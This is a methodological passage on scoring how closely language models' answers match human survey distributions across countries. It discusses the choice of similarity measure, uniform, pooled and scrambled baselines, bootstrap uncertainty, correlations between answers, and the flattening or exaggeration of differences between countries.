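Small differences in survey results can also change which answer counts as correct. On the two-option reading of the question about democracy and the economy, 51.3 per cent of Turks chose democracy. A poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a second poll could easily have put the economy ahead. Every model's accuracy on that question would then have reversed, while the other measures would hardly have changed.

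Accuracy is an appropriate measure for testing whether a model knows which side is ahead. For this test, it helps to leave out questions where the gap between the top two answers is within the poll's margin of error.

### How often the measures disagree

Libovický measured the correlation between squared difference and KL divergence across his combinations of prompt, decoding method, language and country. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures always rise and fall together in proportion.

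| | Correlation between squared difference and KL |
|---|---|
| Overall | 0.465 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.276 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.617 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.691 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.832 |

The overall rank correlation between the two measures is 0.717, which is higher than the ordinary correlation. KL has no upper limit, so a few very large values may have pulled the ordinary correlation down. For Llama 3, even the rank correlation is only 0.389. A study that tested only Llama 3 might have concluded that the two measures have little in common, while one that tested only Mistral might have concluded that the choice between them hardly matters.

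The disagreement extends to the order of the models. When they wrote a justification before each sampled answer, their differences from Americans were:

| | Squared difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.022 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.059 | 1.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.062 | 1.13 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.125 | 0.97 |

Mistral is closest by both squared difference and KL divergence, but the two measures rank the other three models in opposite orders. The choice of measure can also change which method of collecting answers scores better. For Llama 3 with number-only answers, switching from greedy decoding to sampling reduced the squared difference but raised the KL divergence from 1.71 to 2.99.

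In Cao and colleagues' results, the disagreement between their "1−JSD" score and the Wasserstein distance is milder. Before training, the base version of Llama 3 8B ranked first of the seven models on 1−JSD and fourth on Wasserstein distance, although the top four Wasserstein distances were nearly tied, at 0.095 to 0.101. After training, a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek was best on one measure and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 was best on the other.

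Accuracy produced a clearer conflict. On Pew questions from ten countries, before any training, Vicuna (an older model based on Llama 2) had the better "1−JSD" score but the instruction-tuned Llama 3 more often named the most common answer:

| | "1−JSD" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0.690 | 0.360 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.617 | 0.472 |

A likely explanation is that Llama 3 concentrated its probability on one option, more often the right one, and left too little for the others. Llama 3 is therefore the better choice for finding the most common view in a country, and Vicuna is better for estimating the share of people who hold each view.

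### Which measure to use

For unordered options, such as political parties or the most important problem facing a country, the Jensen–Shannon distance is a good default, and it allows comparison with GlobalOpinionQA. Anyone reporting the score should state the base of the logarithm and whether the square root was taken. The function in SciPy, a Python library, returns the distance, which includes the square root, and uses natural logarithms by default. Total variation is better if readers want to know what share of answers would have to change for the two distributions to match.

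For ordered options, the Wasserstein distance, divided by the actual length of the scale, should be the main measure. It needs a second measure because moderate answers score well on it even when people are polarised. The Jensen–Shannon distance works for this on short scales. On a ten-point scale it is too sensitive to one-step shifts, but merging neighbouring points into three or four groups first reduces the problem. Means describe which way a model leans, but they should not be the only measure.

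The best default for "don't know" answers, as for refusals, is to report their share separately and score the remaining answers. Suppose people answer 30, 30, 20 and 10 per cent on a four-point scale, with another 10 per cent saying "don't know", and a model answers 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and never says "don't know". Without the "don't knows", the Wasserstein similarity is 0.96. If a study needs a single number, it can use the Jensen–Shannon distance with "don't know" as a fifth category, which gives a similarity of 0.77. The Wasserstein distance cannot include "don't know" without assigning it a place on the scale.

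Most question sets mix these types. An average of Wasserstein scores from some questions and Jensen–Shannon scores from others has no clear meaning, because the two measures give different scores even for the same answers. It is better to report a separate average for each type of question, or to use the Jensen–Shannon distance throughout and add a Wasserstein average for the ordered questions. Neither option requires new answers from the model, so a study can publish both measures, along with the two distributions for every question, with little extra work.

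## Checking the score against simple baselines

A similarity score is hard to judge without knowing what a respondent with no opinions would score. The simplest such respondent is the uniform baseline, which gives every option the same probability. On a question with two options, this is a coin toss. The table shows the scores of a coin toss and of the model that Durmus and colleagues tested on the question about democracy and the economy, using the same Jensen–Shannon similarity as the earlier examples.

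| | Chose "strong economy" | Normalised entropy | Coin's similarity | Model's similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 48.67% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| United States | 41.2% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Russia | 83.08% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.22 |

The coin scores higher than the model against all three countries. Its highest score is against Turkey, but only because Turks split almost evenly on this question. One model's stated percentages closely matched Mongolia's for the same reason.

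### Why evenly divided populations score well

Normalised entropy measures how evenly a population's answers fall across the options. For a question with k options, where C(o) is the share of people who chose option o,

H = − sum of C(o) × log C(o) / log k

It is 1 if every option has the same share and 0 if everyone chose the same one. The KL divergence between a population C and the uniform baseline U depends on nothing else. Since U gives each option 1/k,

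KL(C, U) = sum of C(o) × log( C(o) / (1/k) ) = log k + sum of C(o) × log C(o) = log k × (1 − H)

With two options and base-2 logarithms, log k is 1, so the divergence is 1 − H. It is 0.0005 for Turkey, 0.022 for the United States and 0.344 for Russia. If a model's answers are close to uniform, its scores will therefore rank countries by how evenly their people split, whatever the questions are about.

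Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use this identity to explain their results, although they print the factor as k instead of log k. Their own score also runs in the other direction, from the model to the population, and KL(U, C) isn't a simple function of entropy. An invented question with four options shows the difference:

| Shares (per cent) | Normalised entropy | KL(C, U) | KL(U, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
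| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 45, 45, 9, 1 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.11 |

The second population is slightly more even, but a uniform model is much further from it in the direction the study used, because the model gives 25 per cent to an answer that 1 per cent of people chose. The Wasserstein distance doesn't follow the identity either, because it depends on where on the scale the answers fall. The uniform baseline scores 0.83 if people split evenly between the two middle options of a four-point scale and 0.67 if they split evenly between the two lowest, although the entropy is 0.5 in both cases. The link between evenness and similarity is therefore only a tendency, and researchers have to check it on real surveys.

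### The census experiment

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran this check on the 25 census questions they had used to measure A-bias. Their reference data were the answers that about 3.2 million people gave to the 2019 American Community Survey.

The researchers first gave the base models the answer options in the survey's own order. How evenly people's answers were spread across the options varied greatly from question to question. Americans split almost evenly on the question about sex, for example, while most answered "no" when asked whether they had given birth in the past 12 months. The base models' answers were about equally even on both questions. Their evenness depended mainly on model size, with larger models giving more even answers.

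Averaging over answer orders removed the differences between base models. Their normalised entropy was then close to 1 for every model size and every question.

The researchers next compared each model's averaged answers with those of the whole American population, those of each of the 50 states, and the uniform baseline. Every model, including the instruction-tuned ones, was closer to the uniform baseline than to any of the human populations. GPT-4 came closest to the human populations, but its answers were closer to the census data than to the uniform baseline on only 6 of the 25 questions.

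They found the same pattern on the opinion questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA when they used the original studies' similarity measures. The more evenly a group's answers were distributed, the more similar the models appeared to that group.

This offers another explanation for some of the results in OpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that base models resemble people with lower incomes and moderate politics because the models all learned from similar internet text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these people's answers were spread more evenly than those of the other income and ideology groups. People aged 65 or over and widowed people, whom all the models matched poorly, had the least evenly spread answers among the age and marital groups. The explanation also fits the scores of the smallest base model, ada, which had the highest similarity to every income and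 ideology group. That would be odd if the score measured how well a model had learned people's opinions.

### How far the finding reaches

A model may spread its answers to a census question evenly across the options only because the question doesn't apply to it. The results on opinion questions partly address this objection, but they don't cover GPT-4 or OpenAI's other models.

Averaging over answer orders can also make the distribution even by itself, as it does with small models that nearly always answer "A". This objection is weaker for the larger base models, whose answers were often close to uniform before averaging.

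A model's answers can also be closer to uniform than to a population's answers and still carry information about that population. Suppose 80 per cent of a population agrees with a statement and a model gives agreement a probability of 0.6. By the study's measure, the model's divergence is 0.03 from the uniform baseline and 0.15 from the population. The test used for GPT-4 would count this question as closer to uniform, although the model leans the same way as the public. If the model did this on most questions, it would estimate the shares poorly but still be a good guide to which answer is more common. Researchers can test for this by checking whether the model tends to give more than an equal share of the probability to the options that people choose more often.

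The entropy of instruction-tuned models varied much more between questions than that of base models, although it generally remained higher than that of the census. In most tuned models, this extra variation didn't bring the answers closer to people's. Tuning tended to reduce the divergence from the census only in models with more than 70 billion parameters. On the OpinionQA questions, before order averaging, the similarity scores of three tuned models did not follow the evenness of the groups' answers. These were Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models, which were trained with the most computing power of the models tested.

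### Concentrated answers

The uniform result is compatible with Santurkar and colleagues' finding that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one option. They measured this with the options in a single order, whereas the uniform result concerns averages over many orders. If a model puts nearly all its probability on "A" in every order, its entropy is near 0 on each prompt, but the entropy of its averaged answer distribution is near 1.

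This probably isn't the whole explanation for text-davinci-003. Its lean towards liberals remained when Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options, which suggests that its choices partly followed the content of the options. If a model prefers the same answer in every order, its answer distribution stays concentrated after averaging over the orders. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups in OpinionQA could be an artefact of order and label biases, but they did not run those questions on the OpenAI models that showed the shift.

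The argument about even groups also fails for a concentrated model. If a model puts all its probability on one of four options, its KL divergence from the uniform baseline is log₂ 4 = 2. Its divergence from a population is log₂(1/q), where q is the share of people who chose the same option. This is 1 if half the people chose it and 3.3 if a tenth did. The model is therefore closer to people than to uniform whenever more than a quarter of them gave its answer, and it appears most similar to the group in which that answer is most common. On the question about democracy, for instance, the model that Durmus and colleagues tested had a higher similarity score with the United States than with Turkey, although Turks split more evenly.

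Many newer models seem to give answers with too little spread. In the three open models that Liu and colleagues tested, the token probabilities were far more concentrated than people's answers, although the percentages the models stated were somewhat too even. *Beyond Averages*, whose models include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also found too little spread. Neither study repeated the census test with order-averaged answers, so they don't show whether its result holds for models from 2025 and 2026. They do suggest that a uniform baseline alone isn't a sufficient check for such models.

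### Baselines for one question

A concentrated model needs a baseline that is equally concentrated but has no information about people. One way to build this baseline is to shuffle the model's probabilities randomly among the options and average the resulting scores. On the question about democracy, shuffling gives the "strong economy" option a probability of 0.0135 half the time and 0.9865 the other half.

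A pooled baseline uses the average answer of all the countries in the comparison. It shows how much of a score comes from knowing how people in general answer. Here the pooled share for a strong economy is the mean of the three countries' shares, 57.65 per cent.

| | United States | Turkey | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Scrambled model | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Uniform baseline | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
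| Pooled answers of the three countries | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Most similar other country | 0.94 (Turkey) | 0.94 (United States) | 0.69 (Turkey) |

The model scores below the uniform and pooled baselines for every country. It scores above its scrambled version for the United States, about the same for Turkey, and far below it for Russia. Comparing the model with its scrambled version therefore shows that it took the side that most Americans took and most Russians did not, which the raw scores obscure. One question is not enough to conclude anything about a country, but the same comparison works for averages over a whole survey.

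The scrambled scores are nearly equal across the three countries, so this baseline gives almost no advantage to an evenly divided public. On ordered scales, random scrambling would move extreme answers towards the middle, which would improve the score under the Wasserstein distance. Reversing the scale in half of the cases avoids this.

The coin is also more similar to Russia than either Turkey or the United States is. A model with no information about a country could therefore look closer to it than any other country does.

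With only three countries in the pool, each country supplies a third of its own baseline, so the two match too easily. A full study should compare each country with the average of the others.

### Pooled and mean-only baselines in practice

The June 2026 study *Beyond Averages* shows how much such baselines can change a conclusion. It used an unpublished 2010 experiment in which 52 Koreans in their twenties imagined shopping for instant noodles under 12 promotions. They said whether they would buy, which of three brands and how many packs. Ten models were then given descriptions of the respondents and answered the same questions.

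The study's pooled baseline, which it calls marginal, predicts the same human distribution for all 12 promotions. Another baseline puts all the probability on the human mean for each promotion, or on the most popular brand. It gets the average exactly right and ignores all disagreement between people. The table gives the distance from the human answers, where lower is better:

| | Brand choice (Jensen–Shannon divergence) | Number of packs (Wasserstein distance) |
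|---|---|---|
| Best model | 0.014 | 1.467 |
| Pooled human answers | 0.074 | 0.641 |
| Human mean or favourite brand only | 0.216 | 2.665 |
| Uniform | 0.109 | 4.623 |

For the number of packs, all ten models did better than the uniform baseline but worse than the pooled one, so they would have looked successful if the study had reported only the uniform baseline. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was more than twice as far from people's answers as the pooled answers were. Eight models beat the mean-only baseline, and two did worse. Most models shifted their average answer with the promotion but did not reproduce the variation in how much people buy.

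Five models had a lower divergence than the pooled baseline on brand choice. This is weaker evidence that the models know about consumers than it seems, because the prompt included each respondent's own brand preferences (for example, 50 per cent for one brand and 30 and 20 per cent for the others), which the pooled baseline did not use.

The promotions changed people's answers only modestly, so the pooled distribution was close to the true distribution for each promotion. Countries differ more than promotions do on many questions, which makes a pooled baseline easier to improve on. A pooled baseline also uses survey data that the model doesn't have, and it isn't available for topics that no survey has covered. A model that scores worse than the baseline can therefore still be useful, but its score isn't evidence of knowledge specific to one country.

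The study's results on whether people would buy at all show that the mean-only baseline is useless for yes-or-no questions. With two options, the share of "yes" answers determines the whole distribution, so a baseline with the right mean matches it perfectly.

### Human groups as baselines

Comparing human populations with each other shows how large a gap is in practice. Libovický calculated the differences between countries on the same World Values Survey questions that he put to four models. The table sets them beside the lowest figure for any model compared with Americans:

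| | Mean squared difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | 0.009 | 0.07 |
| Range for Western countries | 0.009–0.024 | 0.07–0.22 |
| Closest model and the United States | 0.022 | 0.26 |
| Germany and Iran | 0.069 | 0.44 |

The closest model, Mistral 7B, falls within the Western range by squared difference and just outside it by KL divergence. Without the human figures, readers could not tell whether a score of 0.022 or 0.26 is large.

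In OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues compared each of 60 demographic groups with the whole American public, which includes the group itself. Suppose a group makes up half the population, and 40 per cent of its members agree with a statement, compared with 60 per cent of everyone else. The public figure is 50 per cent, so the group is 10 points from the public but 20 points from the people outside it. A model has no such overlap with the public. Comparing each group with everyone outside it would be a fairer baseline, though the correction is small for small groups.

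Santurkar and colleagues also report how closely pairs of groups agree on contentious topics, such as agnostic and Orthodox respondents on abortion. Most models agreed with the public about as much as these two groups agree with each other. However, the models' figure is an average over all the questions, while the groups' figure covers only abortion, a topic that divides them. A fair comparison would require scoring the models on the same abortion questions.

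### Swapping the country at random

When a prompt names a country, a model can score high by giving the same answer it would give for any country. Cao and colleagues tested this by replacing the country in each prompt with a random one, while still scoring the answer against the original country. For example, a prompt might ask how someone from Peru would answer, but the model's answer would be compared with Japanese responses. If the score doesn't fall, naming the correct country didn't improve it.

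| | Right country | Random country | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base, untrained on surveys | 0.765 | 0.764 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned, untrained on surveys | 0.613 | 0.599 | 0.014 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B, untrained on surveys | 0.648 | 0.650 | −0.002 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned, trained on surveys | 0.823 | 0.786 | 0.037 |

The country in the prompt had almost no effect on the score of the base Llama model, the best of the seven before training on survey results. Across the seven models, giving the right country raised the similarity by an average of only 0.005 before this training and 0.026 after it. Cao and colleagues report that using the wrong country lowered scores by an average of 3.7 and 16.7 per cent, but the drops calculated from their published scores are much smaller.

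Training on surveys raised the instruction-tuned Llama's score from 0.613 to 0.823. The trained model still scored 0.786 when given the wrong country, so about four fifths of the improvement did not depend on naming the right one. The model probably learned mostly how people in general answer survey questions, including how much they disagree.

A random replacement may have opinions similar to the original country's, as when Norway replaces Sweden, which makes the difference smaller than it would be with a less similar country. A researcher could also swap each country only with countries whose survey answers clearly differ from its own. The control doesn't apply to prompts that name no country, such as those meant to show the positions a model expresses by default.

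### How certain a ranking is

Most country rankings are based on a sample of questions, and a different sample would have produced somewhat different averages. Researchers can estimate how different by resampling the questions, a method called the bootstrap. For a survey of 144 questions, the researcher draws 144 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates every country's average. The researcher repeats this several thousand times and records how often each country comes first. *Beyond Averages* did this with its 12 promotions, drawing 10,000 resamples to get 95 per cent confidence intervals, although 12 is a small number to resample from.

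Each resample has to use the same questions for all countries. Some questions are harder for a model than others, so the choice of questions moves all countries' averages up or down together without affecting the gap between them.

Liu and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1 show how much this matters. On 144 questions, the model scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile. Suppose the similarity to each country varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that the two countries' scores have a correlation of 0.8. The standard deviation of their difference is then

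0.10 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.063

Dividing the standard deviation by √144 gives a standard error of 0.0053. The 95 per cent interval for the 0.002 gap between the United States and Chile runs from −0.008 to 0.012, and Chile would score higher than the United States in about 35 per cent of resamples. Egypt, at 0.786, is 0.111 below the United States, or about 21 standard errors. Under these assumptions, the results would support the claim that the model resembles Americans more than Egyptians, but not that it resembles Americans more than Chileans.

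Survey questions often come in blocks, such as a series about confidence in different institutions, and a model that does badly on one question in a block may do badly on the rest. Resampling single questions then makes the ranking look too certain. If the 144 questions formed 24 blocks of six, and the differences within a block had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would rise from 0.0053 to 0.0083. Resampling whole blocks accounts for this correlation.

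A bootstrap over questions leaves out errors from other sources, such as the prompt's wording and the number of answers sampled. It also doesn't correct for evenness, because an evenly divided country will score well in nearly every resample. To see how much evenness matters, a researcher can score the uniform baseline against every country and compare that ranking with the model's. If the two are nearly the same, the model's ranking may reflect little more than which populations are most evenly divided. This check also helps when several models agree on a ranking, since models with nearly uniform answers would agree even if they had nothing else in common.

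### Countries with different questions

Rankings based on GlobalOpinionQA have the further problem that countries answered different questions. The first question in its data file, *llm global opinions*, is whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union, and only eight countries, all European, answered it. The question therefore affects the model's similarity to Greece, where 86 per cent chose "too much influence", but not its similarity to Turkey or Japan.

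The number of questions also varies widely by country. In the 11 countries for which Cao and colleagues list counts of Pew questions from GlobalOpinionQA, the totals range from 212 for Czechia to 1,044 for Nigeria. If question difficulty varied equally in both countries, the standard error of Czechia's average would be about 2.2 times that of Nigeria's. The number of World Values Survey questions in their study was more uniform, with 184 or 185 for seven of the eight African countries and 157 for Egypt.

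Durmus and colleagues calculate a country's answer shares only for questions with answers from that country, but their formula for the average sums over all questions and divides by the total number. The formula doesn't define a value for a country's missing questions. Counting them as zero would greatly lower the averages of countries that answered few questions, so the averages presumably cover only the questions each country answered.

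Even then, the ranking can depend on which questions each country answered. Suppose two countries share 200 questions, on which a model scores 0.72 with the first and 0.70 with the second. The first country also answered 800 questions on more difficult topics, where the model scores 0.62. Its overall average is

(200 × 0.72 + 800 × 0.62) / 1,000 = 0.64

The second country now ranks higher, with 0.70, although the model was closer to the first on every question set that allows a comparison.

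Keeping only the questions that all the countries answered avoids this problem, but the more countries a study includes, the fewer questions remain. For a large comparison, a researcher can instead take each country's score on a question, subtract the average score of all the countries that answered it, and then average these differences for each country. This removes much of the effect of difficult questions while keeping most of the data. It works poorly for questions that only a few similar countries answered, such as the one about Germany, because a score can be above average for Europe but low for the world. It is safer to leave such questions out of a worldwide ranking. The researcher should also print the number of questions used next to each country's average.

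## Patterns that question-by-question averages miss

A score that compares one question at a time can't show which answers tend to come from the same person. It also changes only slightly when a model shrinks or exaggerates the differences between countries. Both problems would remain even if every country answered the same questions.

### Identical shares, different links between answers

Suppose researchers ask 100 people in each of two towns whether religion should play a larger role in society and whether mothers of young children should stay at home. The table shows how many people give each combination of answers.

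| | Yes to both | Yes on religion only | Yes on mothers only | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Town B | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Suppose two towns have 100 people each, and in both towns 50 people say yes to each of two questions. Any measure that takes the questions separately shows a perfect match. But in town A the same 50 people say yes to both questions (a correlation of 1), while in town B the two answers are unrelated (a correlation of 0). A campaign looking for people who hold both views would find 50 in town A and 25 in town B.

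Scoring the four combinations of answers, instead of the two questions separately, reveals the difference, with a Jensen–Shannon similarity of 0.44. This only works for very few questions, because ten yes/no questions already have 1,024 combinations. Researchers therefore usually compare the correlations between pairs of questions.

A program can match the human answer shares on every question without a language model by drawing each answer at random from those shares. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, uses this method as a baseline and describes it as the strongest on distributions and the weakest on correlations. Another of its baselines, a Gaussian copula, converts correlated random numbers into answers, which reproduces both the human shares and the human rank correlations. A language model that does worse than the copula adds nothing to what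 the human data already contain, although the copula requires individual people's answers.

### Self-correlation distance

Libovický proposed a measure of these links, the self-correlation distance. A researcher calculates it as follows:

1. Give the model the whole questionnaire in one conversation, and repeat this many times.
2. For each pair of questions, calculate the correlation between the two answers across the conversations. His 143 questions form 10,153 pairs.
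3. Calculate the same correlations across the survey respondents of one country.
4. Subtract one table of correlations from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.

The two towns' correlations differ by 1. A full table lists each pair of questions twice, so the distance between the towns' tables is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. The norm of a single table is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and it is high when answers are strongly linked.

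The table below compares sampled answers to the English questionnaire with those of American respondents, whose norm is 1.66. Greedy decoding produces only one conversation, so it has no correlations to compare.

| | KL divergence | Norm | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, number only | 0.77 | 1.77 | 1.17 |
| Mistral 7B, justification first | 0.26 | 2.80 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3 8B, number only | 2.99 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
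| Llama 3 8B, justification first | 1.47 | 1.70 | 1.29 |
| EuroLLM 9B, number only | 0.72 | 2.55 | 1.56 |
| EuroLLM 9B, justification first | 0.97 | 2.97 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, number only | 1.27 | 3.33 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, justification first | 1.13 | 1.52 | 1.25 |

Mistral with justifications was the closest to Americans question by question, but it had a self-correlation distance of 1.62, while the distances between the six human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. The high norm indicates that Mistral's answers were linked to one another much more tightly than people's were.

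If a model's answers were all unrelated to one another, its correlations would differ from the American ones by at most 1.66, the norm of the American correlations. Mistral's difference was 1.62, so its pattern of correlations was about as far from the American pattern as no correlations at all.

In Libovický's results, question-level match is almost unrelated to structure. Across all his combinations of model, prompt, language and country, the correlation between KL divergence and self-correlation distance was −0.08. This supports a weaker claim than the paradox he describes, in which the setups with the best question-level match often have the worst structure. Justifications improved Mistral's KL divergence and worsened its structure, but they improved both for Qwen. The models' distances exceed those between human populations less consistently than he writes, with a few exceptions such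 as the distance of 0.89 between Chinese respondents and Llama 3 prompted in German.

The figures are comparable only within his paper, since it doesn't state how it scales the norm. Without scaling, the norm would be at least √143, or about 12, because each of the 143 questions correlates perfectly with itself.

The number of conversations also affects the result. With 100 conversations, unrelated questions show chance correlations of about 0.10, compared with 0.02 for the 2,596 Americans in the survey. These raise both the norm and the distance. A researcher can measure this effect by drawing random groups of human respondents, each with as many people as there are conversations, and calculating each group's distance from the full human sample.

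### Whether a session can stand in for a respondent

The measure treats each conversation as a respondent. Libovický takes this assumption from the view of a model as an ensemble of authors. If the model has no persona, only the text of the conversation can link one answer to the next. If he had asked each question in a fresh conversation, the answers would have been unrelated for any model.

A model's earlier answers could influence its later ones in two ways. The model might infer from them what kind of person is speaking and answer consistently with that, which would make the conversation a reasonable stand-in for a respondent. Or it might repeat a pattern, such as giving high numbers, which would correlate its answers to unrelated questions. People's answers show such patterns too, but there is no reason to expect them to be equally strong.

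Shuffling the question order between conversations would help distinguish the two. Links that come from the content should remain, while links that arise only because questions were adjacent should weaken. Reversing half of the scales would expose a tendency to choose high numbers. Libovický ran neither test and acknowledges that a different question order might change the results. Without such tests, a large self-correlation distance shows that the conversations don't resemble a sample of people but doesn't identify the cause.

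### Links between groups

The framework by Williams and colleagues first compares answer distributions question by question, as is usual. It then averages each demographic group's answers to each question and calculates how the questions correlate across groups, which avoids treating a conversation as a person. For example, if groups that value family more also respect authority more, the two questions correlate positively.

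They used ten groups, including women, Germans and conservatives, and the 175 of their World Values Survey questions that have ordered options. They compared two ways of making Phi-3-mini answer for a group. One was a persona prompt. The other was OpinionGPT, a version of the model with extra training on posts from Reddit forums for each group, such as one where people put questions to Germans. OpinionGPT improved the answer distributions more than persona prompts did in eight of the ten groups. On correlations, the order was reversed:

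| | Correlation with the human pattern, single questions | Correlation with the human pattern, 12 topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Human averages, shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| Two random halves of the human respondents | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The gap between either method and the human halves is far larger than the gap between the methods. Persona prompts no longer lead on single questions when the comparison uses the typical size of the error (0.679 for persona prompts and 0.638 for OpinionGPT). Because the study tested only one small model, it is better evidence that a method can lead on one kind of match without leading on the other than that either method is better overall.

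Correlations across groups can also differ greatly from correlations across people. Suppose 60 per cent of people in one country and 40 per cent in another agree with each of two statements, and the two answers are unrelated within each country. The correlation between the answers is then 1 across the two country averages but 0.04 across individuals. A model could therefore reproduce the pattern between groups and still produce unrealistic individuals. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that averaging loses information, and suggest generating whole questionnaires instead.

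### Simulated people who are too consistent

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave newer models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys, and had the models answer as each person. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the models' answers as in the humans'. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in the humans'.

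The highest figures came from GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, so newer and more capable models have not solved the problem. It answered all of a person's questions in one reply, which may have made its answers more consistent. But the two open models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, answered each question separately and were also too consistent. The links between their answers must have come from the persona, probably because the models treated party as a guide to almost every opinion.

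Adding randomness reduces these correlations without making the simulated people more realistic. Reliability here means the correlation between the answers one person gives to the same question on two occasions. If two questions are equally reliable,

observed correlation = correlation between the stable opinions × reliability

Suppose two opinions have a correlation of 0.3 in a human survey with a reliability of 0.8, so people's stable opinions correlate at 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. Suppose also that the stable opinions of a model's personas correlate at 0.6, which is 1.6 times the human figure. If a researcher raises the temperature until reliability falls to 0.5, the observed correlation becomes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. This matches the survey, but half of the variation in the model's answers is noise.

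Bang and colleagues found that higher temperatures, instructions to be diverse and longer life stories all weakened the correlations. But for the Qwen model, these changes left reliability at 33 to 59 per cent of the human level, which was measured by having people answer again after ten days. Researchers who report correlations for simulated respondents should therefore ask each respondent the same questions twice and report reliability as well.

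Their remedy gives each persona stable differences, such as a level of interest in politics and issues on which it departs from its party. At equal reliability, this method had smaller correlation errors than the alternatives for both open models on all three surveys, though the errors were still larger than those between two human samples. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) trains one component to estimate how often answers occur and another to estimate which answers occur together. It also reports a remaining gap between its method and resampling real people.

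### Flattened and exaggerated differences between countries

Country comparisons have a similar blind spot. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure whether simulated countries differ from one another as much as real ones do. For each question, they average the answer distributions of all the countries, with equal weight, and calculate how far each country lies from that average:

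- Cultural divergence (CD) = the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence between each country's answers and the average of all countries, over all questions and countries
- Cultural Divergence Preservation (CDP) = CD of the simulated answers / CD of the human answers

A CDP below 100 per cent means that the model has made countries too similar (flattening), while a value above 100 per cent means that it has exaggerated the differences between them (caricature).

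The question about democracy and the economy shows how this works. The average share for a strong economy across the United States, Turkey and Russia is 57.65 per cent. The three countries' divergences from it are 0.020, 0.006 and 0.057, so the human CD is 0.028. The table adds three imaginary models:

| | Shares for "strong economy": US, Turkey, Russia (per cent) | CD | CDP | Average divergence from the survey |
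|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 41, 49, 83 | 0.028 | 100% | 0 |
| Same answer for every country | 58, 58, 58 | 0 | 0% | 0.028 |
| Exaggerated differences | 10, 50, 95 | 0.117 | 424% | 0.042 |
| United States and Russia swapped | 83, 49, 41 | 0.028 | 100% | 0.094 |

Of the three models, the one that erases every difference has the lowest average divergence from the survey, and the one that swaps two countries has a perfect CDP, so neither measure is sufficient alone.

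Chae and colleagues tested four open models: Gemma-3-4B, two Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and Llama-2-13B. They generated 300 respondents per country for six World Values Survey questions in six countries, and for a 50-item personality test in three. Each model used three persona methods:

- a country prompt, which told the model only that it was an average human being born and living in the country;
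- a method inspired by PersonaHub, a collection of one-line character descriptions, which assigned these characters to a country and expanded them into profiles;
- a method inspired by DeepPersona, which built long profiles of demographics, personality, beliefs and habits.

For the larger Qwen model on the World Values Survey questions, the results were:

| | Average divergence from the survey | CDP |
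|---|---|---|
| Country prompt | 0.247 | 439% |
| PersonaHub-inspired | 0.123 | 61% |
| DeepPersona-inspired | 0.085 | 27% |

The DeepPersona-inspired method had the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence in six of the eight combinations of model and survey, and the lowest Wasserstein distance in seven. It also flattened the differences between countries most in all eight, with CDP between 14 and 59 per cent. The country prompt exaggerated those differences in all eight, with CDP between 184 and 501 per cent, probably because asking for an "average" person produces nearly the same answer every time, so two countries with slightly different opinions can end up with unanimous and opposite answers.

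These percentages make the distortion look larger than it would in percentage points. CD grows roughly with the square of the differences between countries, so a CDP of 25 per cent means the differences are about half as large as the human ones. By this estimate, the differences were roughly 0.4 to 0.8 times their human size with the DeepPersona-inspired method and roughly 1.4 to 2.2 times with the country prompt.

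### Why ordinary distances barely register flattening

If a simulation gives every country the average answer, its mean divergence from the survey equals the human CD, because both compare each country's distribution with the average. On the World Values Survey questions, the human CD was 0.0219, while the median divergence of the real model results was 0.235. A simulation with no differences between countries would therefore have only 9.3 per cent of a typical model's error. On the personality test, it would have 2.3 per cent.

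A method can easily make up for that loss by matching people's average answer or the spread of their answers. *Beyond Averages* found something similar with shopping promotions, where a single pooled human distribution came closer to the number of packs people bought than any model did.

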